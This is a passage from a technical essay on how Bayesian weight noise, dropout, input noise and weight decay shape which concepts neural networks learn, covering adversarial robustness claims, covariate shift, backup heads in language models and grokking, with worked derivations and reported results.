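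Carbone, Bortolussi and their co-authors had also averaged the gradients of the separate sampled networks. A Bayesian network outputs the average of its sampled networks' predictions, so a stronger attack follows the gradient of the loss on that average. Very large raw scores also caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images. The attack made no progress on those images, so the network appeared robust.

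After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, accuracy under PGD attacks on MNIST fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.1% for the mean-field network. They dispute that the theorem explains what happens in real networks, but not the theorem itself.

They then trained their own Bayesian networks with four inference methods on three image datasets. Under PGD attacks, the HMC network was 0.6% accurate on MNIST and 6.7% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 1.1% and 8.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. They found no significant difference for smaller perturbations either.

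Bayesian uncertainty might still reveal an attack. To check, Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images, had the network reject the inputs it was least certain about, and averaged its accuracy over all rejection rates. Random rejection would score about 50%. When the attack targeted both the label and the uncertainty, three approximate methods scored between 18% and 27% on MNIST. HMC scored 60% on MNIST but only 41% on Fashion-MNIST.

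When the altered half of the MNIST images had random noise of similar size instead, every method scored above 98%. A linear score Σ w_i x_i helps explain the contrast. If the weights are of similar size |w|, random changes of size ε to d pixels partly cancel and move the score by about ε|w|√d. An attacker who chooses the sign of every change moves it by ε|w|d, which is 28 times as much for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Training with noisy weights exposes a network to random disturbances, so it is not surprising that it gives little protection against deliberate ones.

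I am convinced that Bayesian networks are not inherently robust to attack, at least for these methods and datasets. The evidence on relevance maps is less settled. Carbone and colleagues also used averaged gradients in their relevance-map experiments, along with attacks aimed directly at the maps, and Feng and colleagues did not repeat those experiments.

### Weights that the data never constrain

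Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. For example, a photograph of a cat should still be labelled "cat" after the camera adds noise. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared HMC networks with single networks trained to find the most probable weights, in practice by using weight decay. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, a Bayesian ResNet-20 (a 20-layer image network) was over five percentage points more accurate than the single network. On heavily pixelated versions, it was 25 points less accurate (44% against 69%).

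The explanation involves pixels that are always black in the training data, such as those in the corners of MNIST images. The weights attached to these pixels are multiplied by zero during training, so they have no effect on the predictions. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for each of these weights is therefore the same as its prior. The Bayesian network draws them at random from that prior, whereas weight decay shrinks them to zero in the single network. Without weight decay, they would stay at their random starting values. When noise lights up the corners at test time, the single network multiplies it by zero, while the Bayesian network multiplies it by random weights.

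One might expect the random weights to cancel, as the gradients do in Carbone and colleagues' theorem. A single hidden unit shows why they cancel only for small disturbances. Suppose the ordinary pixels contribute 1 to the unit, and a normally black pixel with brightness u contributes wu, where w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation α. Writing s = α|u|, the unit's average output is

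E[ReLU(1 + wu)] = Φ(1/s) + s·φ(1/s)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. When s = 0.2, the average is 1.00, so the black pixel has practically no effect. At s = 1 it is 1.08, and at s = 3 it is 1.76, because ReLU cuts off the negative values that would have balanced the positive ones. With w = 0, the output is 1 at any brightness.

A value of s = 3 is realistic. In one of their MNIST tests, Izmailov and colleagues used a prior with standard deviation 0.1 and noise with standard deviation 3. With these settings, a hundred normally black pixels would give s = 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3.

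The problem extends to any linear dependence among the inputs. If two pixels always have the same brightness x, they contribute (w₁ + w₂)x, and the data constrain only the sum of the weights. The difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior spread and distorts predictions as soon as the two pixels differ. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, only dependencies within the patches the filter covers matter.

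Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images in chosen directions. The Bayesian and single networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most. But along the 50 directions in which the images varied least, the single network was very robust and the Bayesian one was not. The explanation also fits results for other disturbances. Noise, which breaks linear dependencies, hurt the Bayesian networks badly, whereas shifting an image sideways, which leaves the patches much as they were, did little harm to a convolutional one.

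A very small training set constrains fewer directions. With 50 MNIST training images, the HMC network was 53.4% accurate and the single network was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

This failure comes from the random weights, which training never adjusted. They encode nothing about the data, so the failure has little to do with the concepts the network has learned. A Bayesian network could therefore have fewer complex concepts, as Ren and colleagues argue, and still be more fragile on unfamiliar inputs.

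### Repairing the prior

Since these weights simply follow the prior, the natural repair is to change the prior. Heavier-tailed priors did not solve the problem. Izmailov and colleagues proposed one that uses the covariance matrix Σ of the training inputs. For the weights w of the first layer, it is

w ∼ N(0, cΣ + εI)

where c sets the overall scale, ε is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. In a direction where the inputs have variance v, the weights have prior variance cv + ε. If the inputs never vary in that direction, only ε is left, and the weights stay close to zero. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

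The prior made a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 considerably more robust, especially to noise, and they often matched ensembles of ten ordinary networks. However, the CIFAR-10 network still did worse than a single ordinary network when the contrast changed, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed an additional prior, which limited the sum of the weights in each filter.

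The new prior also did not stop the networks from learning a spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on digits in which ten pixels revealed the correct label, then tested them on images without this clue. Averaging raised the accuracy of convolutional networks from 49% for a single network to 64% for a Bayesian network with either prior and 73% for an ensemble. In the fully connected network, the new prior lowered accuracy from 91% to 87%. The new prior is based on variance, so it allows large weights on any pixels that vary a great deal in the training data, whether they are useful or, like these ten, misleading.

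### A cruder posterior can be more robust

One might expect a more accurate approximation of the posterior to give a more robust network. Izmailov and colleagues found the reverse when they compared a mean-field network with an HMC network on altered MNIST images:

| Test images | Single network | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
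| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The two pixels of equal brightness show how a worse approximation can help. Suppose each weight has prior variance 1, and the data are equivalent to one measurement of w₁ + w₂ with variance 1/99. In the exact posterior, the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior variance of 2. A mean-field network treats the weights as independent, so it can't fix their sum while leaving their difference free. Its best fit gives each weight a variance of 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, which reduces the variance of the difference to 0.02. The approximation therefore removes a sensitivity that the exact posterior would keep. It doesn't help with pixels that are always black, because the data leave each of their weights unconstrained.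 This may be why the mean-field network still did worse than the single network under Gaussian noise.

Other common approximations, such as ensembles and dropout left on at test time, avoid much of the problem because they stay close to a single trained network. Both give at best rough samples from the posterior.

The data largely determine which concepts a network keeps where they constrain its response to inputs, but the choice of prior and approximation matters more elsewhere. It is therefore risky to extend Ren and colleagues' result beyond the mean-field networks they studied. Their argument depends on how much noise each weight retains, and a different approximation can distribute that noise quite differently.

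### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

HMC is far too slow for large language models, so recent work applies Bayesian methods only to a small part of the model. This work builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns an update BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has about 66,000 numbers to learn instead of 17 million. A Bayesian version learns a distribution over A, B or both, and averages the predictions from several samples.

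Most studies in this area measure calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests can show little beyond calibration, because fine-tuning of any kind barely improves the model on many of them. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, for example, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On a new task, predicting the output of a logic circuit, it raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%, which leaves more room for methods to differ.

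They also found that temperature scaling was often competitive with Bayesian methods on the usual tests. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data. It changes the model's confidence but not its top-ranked answer, so it can't remove a concept. If temperature scaling matches a Bayesian method on calibration, better calibration is poor evidence that the Bayesian method changed what the model learned. On one dataset, differences between all the methods shrank as the training set grew, much as the gap between HMC and single networks did on MNIST.

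Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy under shift in *Bayesian-LoRA*. Their method gives LoRA's matrices A and B a more flexible distribution than independent Gaussians. They report strong calibration on shifted data but describe accuracy there only as competitive. They expect ordinary and Bayesian LoRA to differ mainly in confidence and to have similar accuracy, because the average update comes from the same family of functions in both.

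Neither study examines which features or interactive concepts the fine-tuned models use. In both studies, brittle concepts from pretraining also remain in the frozen weights, which have no uncertainty to weaken them, so the small Bayesian update can at most learn to counteract them.

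## Which concepts does dropout suppress?

Dropout disturbs a network more bluntly than random weights do, because it deletes values. When it acts on the inputs, an interaction among several variables can influence the output only if none of them is deleted. At a dropout rate of p, k variables all survive with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, worked out how this affects a network's output and training.

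### How much of an interaction survives

Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction of k variables differently from the Harsanyi dividend, as the part of the output's variation across the dataset that no smaller group of variables can explain. For example, the output might be the product x₁x₂ of two independent variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the Harsanyi dividend assigns the whole output to the pair. Under Lengerich and colleagues' definition, two-thirds of the variation belongs to the single variables, because knowing either one helps predict the product. Interaction orders measured in these two ways are therefore not directly comparable.

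Write the network's output as F(x) = Σ f_u(x), where f_u is the pure interaction of the variables in the set u. If m is a random dropout mask, the average output over masks is

E_m F(m ⊙ x) = Σ_u ((1 − p)^|u| f_u(x) + a_u(x))

where a_u is whatever remains of an interaction when some of its variables are zero. This remainder averages to zero over the data. For a product it is zero everywhere, since one deleted factor removes the whole product, and the surviving share is then exactly (1 − p)^k:

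| Variables in the interaction | Share surviving at p = 0.5 | Share surviving at p = 0.1 | Possible interactions among 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 25 |
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 300 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% | 2,300 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 66% | 12,650 |

The paper's text gives 12.5% for four variables at p = 0.5, but its theorem gives that figure for three. The average gradient from an interaction shrinks by the same factor, so the network also learns complex interactions more slowly. Lengerich and colleagues found that heavy dropout in untrained networks shrank the gradients for a first-order effect only slightly but those for a fourth-order effect severely.

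In practice, dropout also divides the surviving values by 1 − p, which might seem to undo the shrinkage. For a product of four inputs at p = 0.5, the division does restore the average: the product is sixteen times too large under one mask in sixteen, and zero under the rest. But an output like that is always wrong, and training with squared error will reduce it. Let M be the masked product divided by its normal value f, so that E(M) = 1 and E(M²) = (1 − p)^(−k). The strength c that minimises E(f − cMf)² is

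c = E(M)/E(M²) = (1 − p)^k

or one-sixteenth in this example. The shrinkage comes back through the variance, much as it did in Ren and colleagues' derivation for noisy weights. This calculation allows only one adjustable strength, however. A large network could learn separate rules for complete and incomplete inputs, so the formula is a better guide to the pressure on an interaction than to its final size.

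More training data does not weaken dropout's effect, because dropout is applied anew to every example. At p = 0.5, all three parts of the drug warning reach the network in only one in eight cases, however many cases there are. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that networks with different dropout rates will learn different functions even with unlimited data. In a Bayesian network, by contrast, the penalty for certainty applies once to the whole training set, so enough examples can outweigh it.

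They see this as a counterweight to the many complex patterns a network could find by accident, and say the shrinkage effectively cancels the growth in possible interactions. However, the shrinkage only partly offsets that growth. With 25 inputs and p = 0.5, the number of interactions times the surviving share still rises from 12.5 at order one to about 790 at order four, and it peaks at order eight, compared with orders twelve and thirteen without dropout. Summed over all orders, though, dropout reduces the total from over 33 million to about 25,000.

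### What the trained networks learned

Lengerich and colleagues measured the interactions inside a trained network by approximating it with decision trees. Trees limited to one variable captured the first-order effects, trees limited to two captured the pairwise effects in what remained, and so on. On networks with a known rule, this method recovered the correct interaction orders from 10,000 samples but exaggerated the high-order interactions with only 100.

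The cleanest test used 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and an unrelated random target, so any pattern a network found was accidental. In networks with three hidden layers of 32 units, dropout made these accidental effects smaller overall and weakened the high-order ones most.

On the same data, weight decay weakened high-order interactions only modestly, much less than dropout did. It matched dropout only at strengths where training became unstable, and at strengths above 0.2 the networks gave the same output for every input. Early stopping did not specifically suppress high-order interactions either, but it combined well with dropout. Networks already tend to learn simple functions first, and dropout further delays the complex ones.

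When the data contain real interactions, the same pressure can hurt performance. Lengerich and colleagues took a standard collection of documents in 20 categories and added k random numbers between 0 and 1 to each document. They made a new 21st category the correct label whenever all k numbers exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. This decline fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. For k = 3, dropout rates of 0.125 and 0.25 both gave 41% accuracy, compared with 39% without dropout, and results varied by a percentage point or two between runs.

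The result was clearer on data from New York's bicycle-sharing scheme, where the best dropout rate was zero. Demand for bicycles depends on real second- and third-order interactions because cyclists plan around hourly, daily and weekly cycles. Dropout cannot distinguish real interactions from accidental ones of the same order, so it helps when most of the complex patterns a network could learn are accidental.

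Dropout also distorts estimates of confidence. Some engineers leave it on when the network makes predictions and treat the spread of the outputs under different masks as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a network has perfectly learned to output 1 only if k binary inputs are all on. When they are all on and the dropout rate p is 0.1, the variance of its output is 0.09 for k = 1 and 0.23 for k = 4, close to the maximum of 0.25. Lengerich and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks with ample training data. When they retrained the networks on resampled data, the estimated uncertainty was low at every order, but dropout made the fourth-order rule look very uncertain. A drug warning that depends on three conditions could therefore appear doubtful even when the evidence for it is very strong.

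### Dropout on hidden units

When dropout is applied to hidden units, as it often is, k counts the hidden units that must be active together. A face detector that combines three image regions is a third-order interaction among the inputs. But if a single hidden unit already represents the face, later layers need only that unit, and its signal survives with probability 1 − p. Dropout on hidden units therefore suppresses interactions among those units, not complex input concepts as such. Lengerich and colleagues use this to explain the common advice to apply more dropout in deeper layers, because early layers must combine pixels or words into useful features, while deeper ones can mostly add up evidence.

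A network can adapt to this pressure by keeping copies of a feature in several units. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a feature that needs four units at once survives about 6% of the time, while a feature that needs only one of four copies survives about 94% of the time. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout cut the number of effective features in small networks by up to half, and they propose that this happens because copies take up capacity.

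When Lengerich and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 32 to 128 units in the random-data experiment, dropout on hidden units had only a small effect on high-order interactions, while dropout on the inputs worked as well as before. Spare units may also explain this difference, since a wider layer has more room for copies but the number of inputs stays the same.

In the model analysed in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025), dropout suppresses errors that hidden units share, regardless of the concept's order. Two hidden units in the network learn the same target from noisy labels. Without dropout, both units absorb the same noise at every step and their errors reinforce each other, whereas with dropout each unit sometimes trains alone, so the errors partly cancel. The best schedule used no dropout at first, while the units were still learning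 the target quickly, and then gradually increased it. When the labels were noisier, the best schedule used more dropout and introduced it earlier.

### Three effects of one mask

A training step first computes a prediction (the forward pass) and then works backwards to update the weights. Dropout normally uses the same mask for both. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, separated the consequences for a network with one hidden layer:

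- The prediction becomes noisy, because some units are missing from the forward pass.
- The missing units skip the update, while the others take larger steps.
- Using the same mask in both directions changes the average update, which adds a penalty to the loss.

For squared error, the penalty has a simple form. If each of n hidden units adds φ_i/n to the output v, the expected loss under dropout is

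(y − v)² + (p/(1 − p)) · (1/n²) · Σ φ_i²

The second term, the variance of the output, pushes a network to spread a feature over many units. When every φ_i is 1 and p = 0.5, the variance equals 1/n, which is about 0.03 for 32 units and 0.00025 for 4,000.

The penalty thus fades as the network gets wider. Chizat and colleagues prove that it persists in the limit of infinite width only if the learning rate (the size of the training steps) shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n and dropout leaves only a limited number of units active at each step. They consider such learning rates impractical. At larger learning rates, dropout becomes equivalent to masking only the updates. The full network makes the prediction, and training then uses the error to update a random selection of its units.

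They also tested the effects separately, in a network with 4,000 hidden units that learned to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit. Masking only the updates gave almost the full benefit of dropout. Adding noise to the forward pass either gave no further benefit or did harm, unless the updates used the same mask.

Masking the updates does not directly penalize fragile concepts. The loss is computed on the intact network, so a pattern adds no extra loss by needing fifty units at once. Chizat and colleagues did not measure interactions, and their theory covers only networks with one hidden layer. Still, it agrees with Lengerich and colleagues' finding that dropout on hidden units had little effect in wider layers. Dropout on the inputs looks more dependable for discouraging complex concepts.

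### Backup components in language models

To locate a concept in a language model, researchers often switch off parts of the network and see what changes. Spare copies of the concept would interfere with this, because the network could still use one copy when another is switched off. Language models are usually transformers, whose layers each add their output to a running total. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one word to another.

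Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a circuit (a group of components responsible for a behaviour) of 26 attention heads, three of which did most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. When they knocked out all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They labelled the eight most influential of these other heads "backup" heads, and guessed that dropout was the cause, since it trains a model to cope with missing parts.

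*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reproduced the pattern by switching off groups of heads in 240 combinations. The backup heads looked relatively unimportant while the main heads were active. But the strongest interaction was between the main heads and two heads that suppress names already copied, which suggests that backup heads are only part of the explanation.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model, trained without dropout, as it recalled facts. When the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, later layers compensated. In the middle of the network, this self-repair restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues say that they disprove the dropout explanation, but their result shows only that self-repair can arise without dropout. Dropout could still have contributed to self-repair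 in GPT-2. They conjecture that ordinary training occasionally breaks components and so has a similar effect to dropout.

Some self-repair needs no spare copies. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single heads from several model families and found self-repair in all of them, though it was incomplete and varied greatly between words. One family was LLaMA, whose developers did not report using dropout, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025).

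Part of the effect comes from a normalisation step, in which the model divides the running total by its size before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score of 15. If removing it raises the remaining scores by 2%, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of only 0.21. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Another part comes from neurons that normally dampen the head's contribution. If the head adds 1 and these neurons subtract 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the neurons stop subtracting too.

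Neither mechanism involves a second copy of the concept. Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, in which heads in several layers can do the same job and the later ones act only if the earlier ones haven't done it. That would be real redundancy, but it wouldn't require dropout. Rushing and Nanda note that heads for some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous word, don't seem to be repaired.

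The best evidence that dropping components can create backups comes from a toy model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, trained a transformer with two attention layers to copy a number. During training, they dropped each layer with probability 0.4, but never both at once. A model that relied on a single layer would have failed roughly 30% of the time. The model instead learned to copy the number in both layers, so that either was enough. The final layer, which they never dropped, had no duplicate.

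Ordinary dropout deletes individual activations, a much smaller loss than a whole layer, so the toy model doesn't establish what happened in GPT-2. Other recent work is also inconclusive. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning on sentences like the one about Mary and John increased self-repair, and suggested dropout as a contributing cause without testing it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found no strong, compact backup after removing a circuit for the concept of animacy, though the search could have missed one spread thinly over many components. None of these studies compared two language models that differed only in dropout, which would be the most direct test.

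Backup components would make it harder to delete an unwanted concept. Vigouroux and Sharkey's method is designed to find the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour, and in the toy model it missed many of the duplicates. Deleting only the components it found would probably have left the model able to copy. If dropout has a similar effect in large models, the concepts that survive it will be harder to remove.

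## What do added noise and weight decay penalise?

Dropout deletes parts of an input or hidden layer, while noise injection only shifts the values. Weight decay keeps the weights small without altering the input or hidden layers. In a linear model, adding noise to the inputs is equivalent to weight decay. In a network with hidden layers, the two methods differ and weaken different concepts.

### Noise on the inputs of a linear model

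Suppose a model predicts a number v = w·x, and training adds Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every input. The prediction becomes w·x + w·ε. The second part has mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖², so the expected squared error is

E(y − w·(x + ε))² = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖²

This is ordinary training plus weight decay of strength λ = 2σ², and the equality is exact however large the noise.

The penalty falls hardest on features that vary little. If a feature has standard deviation s across the data, is uncorrelated with the others and would have weight w₀ without noise, its best weight with noise is

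w = w₀ · s²/(s² + σ²)

With σ = 0.1, a feature with s = 1 keeps 99% of its weight, one with s = 0.1 keeps half, and one with s = 0.02 keeps 4%.

A little noise can leave the imperceptible brittle features that Ilyas and colleagues studied largely intact, because its effect depends on the size of the whole pattern, not its size at any one pixel. A pattern that shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by 0.01 has a total size of 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, so it keeps 97% of its weight. The noise averages out over that many values, which is also why adding it protects poorly against deliberate attacks.

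### The penalty on the input gradient

For a nonlinear network f, small noise adds two terms to the expected squared error:

E(y − f(x + ε))² ≈ (y − f)² + σ²‖∇f‖² − σ²(y − f)∇²f

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and ∇²f is the sum of its second derivatives. The last term is awkward because it can be negative, but *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that it vanishes. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best f(x) is almost exactly the average target for that input, so the errors y − f cancel on average even if individual errors are large. The remaining penalty is on the squared gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

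A product of k variables, each equal to 1, has a squared gradient norm of k, so the penalty is kσ². This is the weak-noise limit of the variance that Ren and colleagues derived for interactive concepts. That variance grows exponentially with k because of terms that the gradient penalty leaves out.

Bishop also derived the penalty for classifiers. If a is the raw score for a class and p the probability that the network computes from it, the penalty is

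(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖∇a‖²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network gives two classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%. A steep response is therefore penalised about 25 times as heavily near the boundary between two classes as it is deep inside one. Noise thus pushes the boundary away from the training examples more than it smooths the network everywhere.

For stronger noise, it is more useful to describe the effect as blurring. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, observed that a network trained on noisy inputs in effect learns a copy of the target blurred by the noise distribution. If σ is 0.1, a target wave that repeats every 1 unit keeps 82% of its height, but one that repeats every 0.2 units keeps less than 1%, so fine detail disappears whether or not it was real. Reed and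 colleagues also note that training needs many more passes to average over the noise.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to noise in the hidden layers. For squared error, the main penalty is

Σ_k σ_k² ‖J_k‖²

where σ_k is the noise level in layer k and J_k contains the derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's activations. In a six-layer network with noise before every layer, the weights of the last layer affect all six terms and those of the first layer affect only one. The pressure towards smoothness is therefore strongest near the output.

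They tested this by training networks to reproduce a sum of ten waves of different frequencies. The networks trained with noise learned functions with less high-frequency content, and each layer was smoother than the one before. In other tests, they removed the noise and added the penalty directly to the loss. The test loss followed almost the same course as with noise, so the formula captures most of the noise's effect. The formula doesn't show which concepts disappeared, since a sharp response to one pixel and a sharp response to ten pixels jointly both count as high frequency.

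### Flipping bits

When the inputs are binary, the effect of noise on complexity has an exact form. Write each bit as +1 or −1. Any function of the bits is then a weighted sum of products such as x₁x₃x₄, and the number of bits in a product is its degree. If noise flips each bit independently with probability q, the average of a noisy bit is (1 − q)x − qx = (1 − 2q)x. A product of k bits therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2q)^k:

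| Degree k | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 11% | 0.6% |

Degree differs from the order of an interactive concept. The product of k bits is their parity, or whether the number of −1s is odd or even. An AND of k bits is a mixture of products of every degree up to k, and noise weakens it less than it weakens the parity. At q = 0.1, if all ten bits of an AND are on, they all stay on with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

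A network can still learn a rule despite heavy shrinkage. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that noise makes parity a less reliable guess on parity data, but no other rule does better. In the paper's experiments, some transformers learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 from noisy inputs, even though flipping any one of the four always changes the answer.

Noise can affect an AND more severely. Suppose every combination of bits is equally common and all seven bits of an AND appear to be on. At q = 0.1, the probability that all seven were really on is 0.9⁷, or 48%. The best yes-or-no answer is then always "no", so the concept no longer affects the network's decisions. The three-part drug warning would still affect them until q reached about 0.21.

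Peters and colleagues found that failures like this are typical. They trained transformers on noisy examples of 3,200 random rules, each depending on at least five of ten bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually learned a simpler rule than the true one and made mistakes on clean data. However, at flip rates below about 10%, the true rule was usually still the best predictor of the noisy data, so mild noise would often leave such rules intact.

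Peters and colleagues also built a case in which the true rule and a much simpler one predicted noisy data almost equally well. The transformers learned the simpler rule. They could learn the true rule when an extra term in the loss rewarded sensitivity to single bits, but only if the strength of that term was within a narrow range. The transformers' preference for simple rules thus adds to the effect of the noise.

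High-degree terms seem to carry little weight in large language models anyway. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) estimated in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* that terms above degree 15 carry at most 2% of the total weight in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma on inputs of 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

### Noise on the weights

Noise can also act on the weights. If training adds Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation s to every weight, the expected loss is approximately

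E L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + (s²/2) Σ_i ∂²L/∂w_i²

The first-order changes in the loss average to zero, leaving a term that depends on its curvature. Noise on the weights therefore favours flat minima, where small weight changes hardly raise the loss.

Sharpness-aware training replaces the average disturbance with the worst one. It looks for weights that minimise

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + δ)

where ρ limits the size of the disturbance. In practice, each step computes the gradient, moves a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient again there, and applies this second gradient to the original weights. That roughly doubles the cost of training. At a minimum, random noise responds to the sum of the curvatures in all directions, while the worst-case disturbance responds to the steepest direction alone. A network with millions of weights can have one very sharp direction that random noise almost never finds.

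A network with two weights shows what flatness favours. Let the output be abx, with x = 1 and a target of 1, so any pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. Noise on the weights adds an expected loss of

s²(a² + b²) + s⁴

For a = b = 1 the first term is 2s², and for a = 10, b = 0.1 it is about 100s². The worst-case disturbance gives the same comparison, with ρ² in place of s². Both methods penalise the balanced pair less, although the two networks compute the same function.

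This is a serious limitation if the aim is to control which concepts a network encodes. A flat minimum and a sharp one can encode the same brittle concept with differently arranged weights. Camuto and colleagues found that noise in the hidden layers led to flatter minima as well as smoother functions, but they describe the link between flatness and generalisation as contentious.

In a model with one linear layer, weight noise of a fixed size doesn't change the solution, because the error it adds, s²‖x‖², doesn't depend on the weights. In the two-weight network, the main term of the added error is ordinary weight decay. The effect of weight noise on a concept therefore depends on how many layers the concept passes through. Variational Bayesian training is more flexible because it also learns how much noise to apply to each weight.

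### Why small weights favour shared patterns

With a single layer, weight decay shrinks a pattern by a proportion that depends on how much its inputs vary, not on how strong the pattern is, and it never removes one completely. With two layers it can remove weak patterns entirely. In the two-weight network, the smallest value of a² + b² for a given product ab = m is 2m, so the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) becomes λm. Suppose the data call for a strength t and the loss is ½(t − m)². The best strength is then

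m = t − λ if t > λ, and 0 otherwise

With λ = 0.1, a pattern of strength 1 falls to 0.9 and one of strength 0.05 falls to 0. A single-layer model with the same loss and λ would reduce them to 0.91 and 0.045.

The same calculation applies to layers with many units. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent patterns it passes on. When one such layer follows another, weight decay penalises the sum of the strengths of the patterns they pass on together, so the weak ones drop to zero and the rank falls. Weight noise has much the same effect here if the inputs vary equally in all directions. Networks with nonlinear units don't follow the formula exactly.

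Weight decay also penalises a network less when inputs share a hidden unit. Suppose 100 different inputs all need an output of 1. If each has its own hidden unit, with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, the total squared weight is 200. If they share one hidden unit, the smallest possible total is 20, with a squared outgoing weight of 10 and a squared incoming weight of 0.1 for each input. Sharing reduces the penalty by a factor of ten here, and this factor grows with the number of inputs.

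The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) can also favour a low rank, so a low rank does not prove that weight decay was responsible. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained a linear network to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, using only some of the pairings. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution of rank four, the lowest that could solve the task, and it worked on the unseen pairings. An optimiser that learned all the patterns at the same speed fitted the training data equally well but memorised each pairing separately.

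### Grokking

Grokking is the best-studied example of weight decay favouring one concept over another. A network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, then abruptly improves on them after much more training. The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 112, the answer to a + b is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, and there are 12,769 possible questions.

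In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that two circuits compete inside the network, one that memorises answers and one that computes them. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores for the correct answer from small weights. Once both circuits get the training examples right, larger scores still reduce the data loss, while weight decay penalises larger weights. Training can reduce both the loss and the penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

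The general circuit does not change when the training set grows, but the memorising circuit has to store each new example. Suppose that memorising takes one unit of squared weight per example and the general rule takes 1,000 units in total. Memorising then takes less squared weight than the rule below 1,000 examples and more above that. Varma and colleagues call the crossover the critical dataset size.

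Grokking is delayed because the network learns the general circuit more slowly. In a simplified simulation with one adjustable strength for each circuit, the late improvement appeared only when the general circuit was both slower to learn and more efficient. The general circuit never became dominant when it was less efficient, and there was no delay when the network learned both circuits at the same speed.

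Varma and colleagues made four predictions and tested them on small transformers:

- **Efficiency.** Networks that could only memorise, because their labels were random, needed larger weights to reach the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks using the general rule did not.
- **Ungrokking.** A network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on too few examples. Test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero once the remaining dataset was below a critical size.
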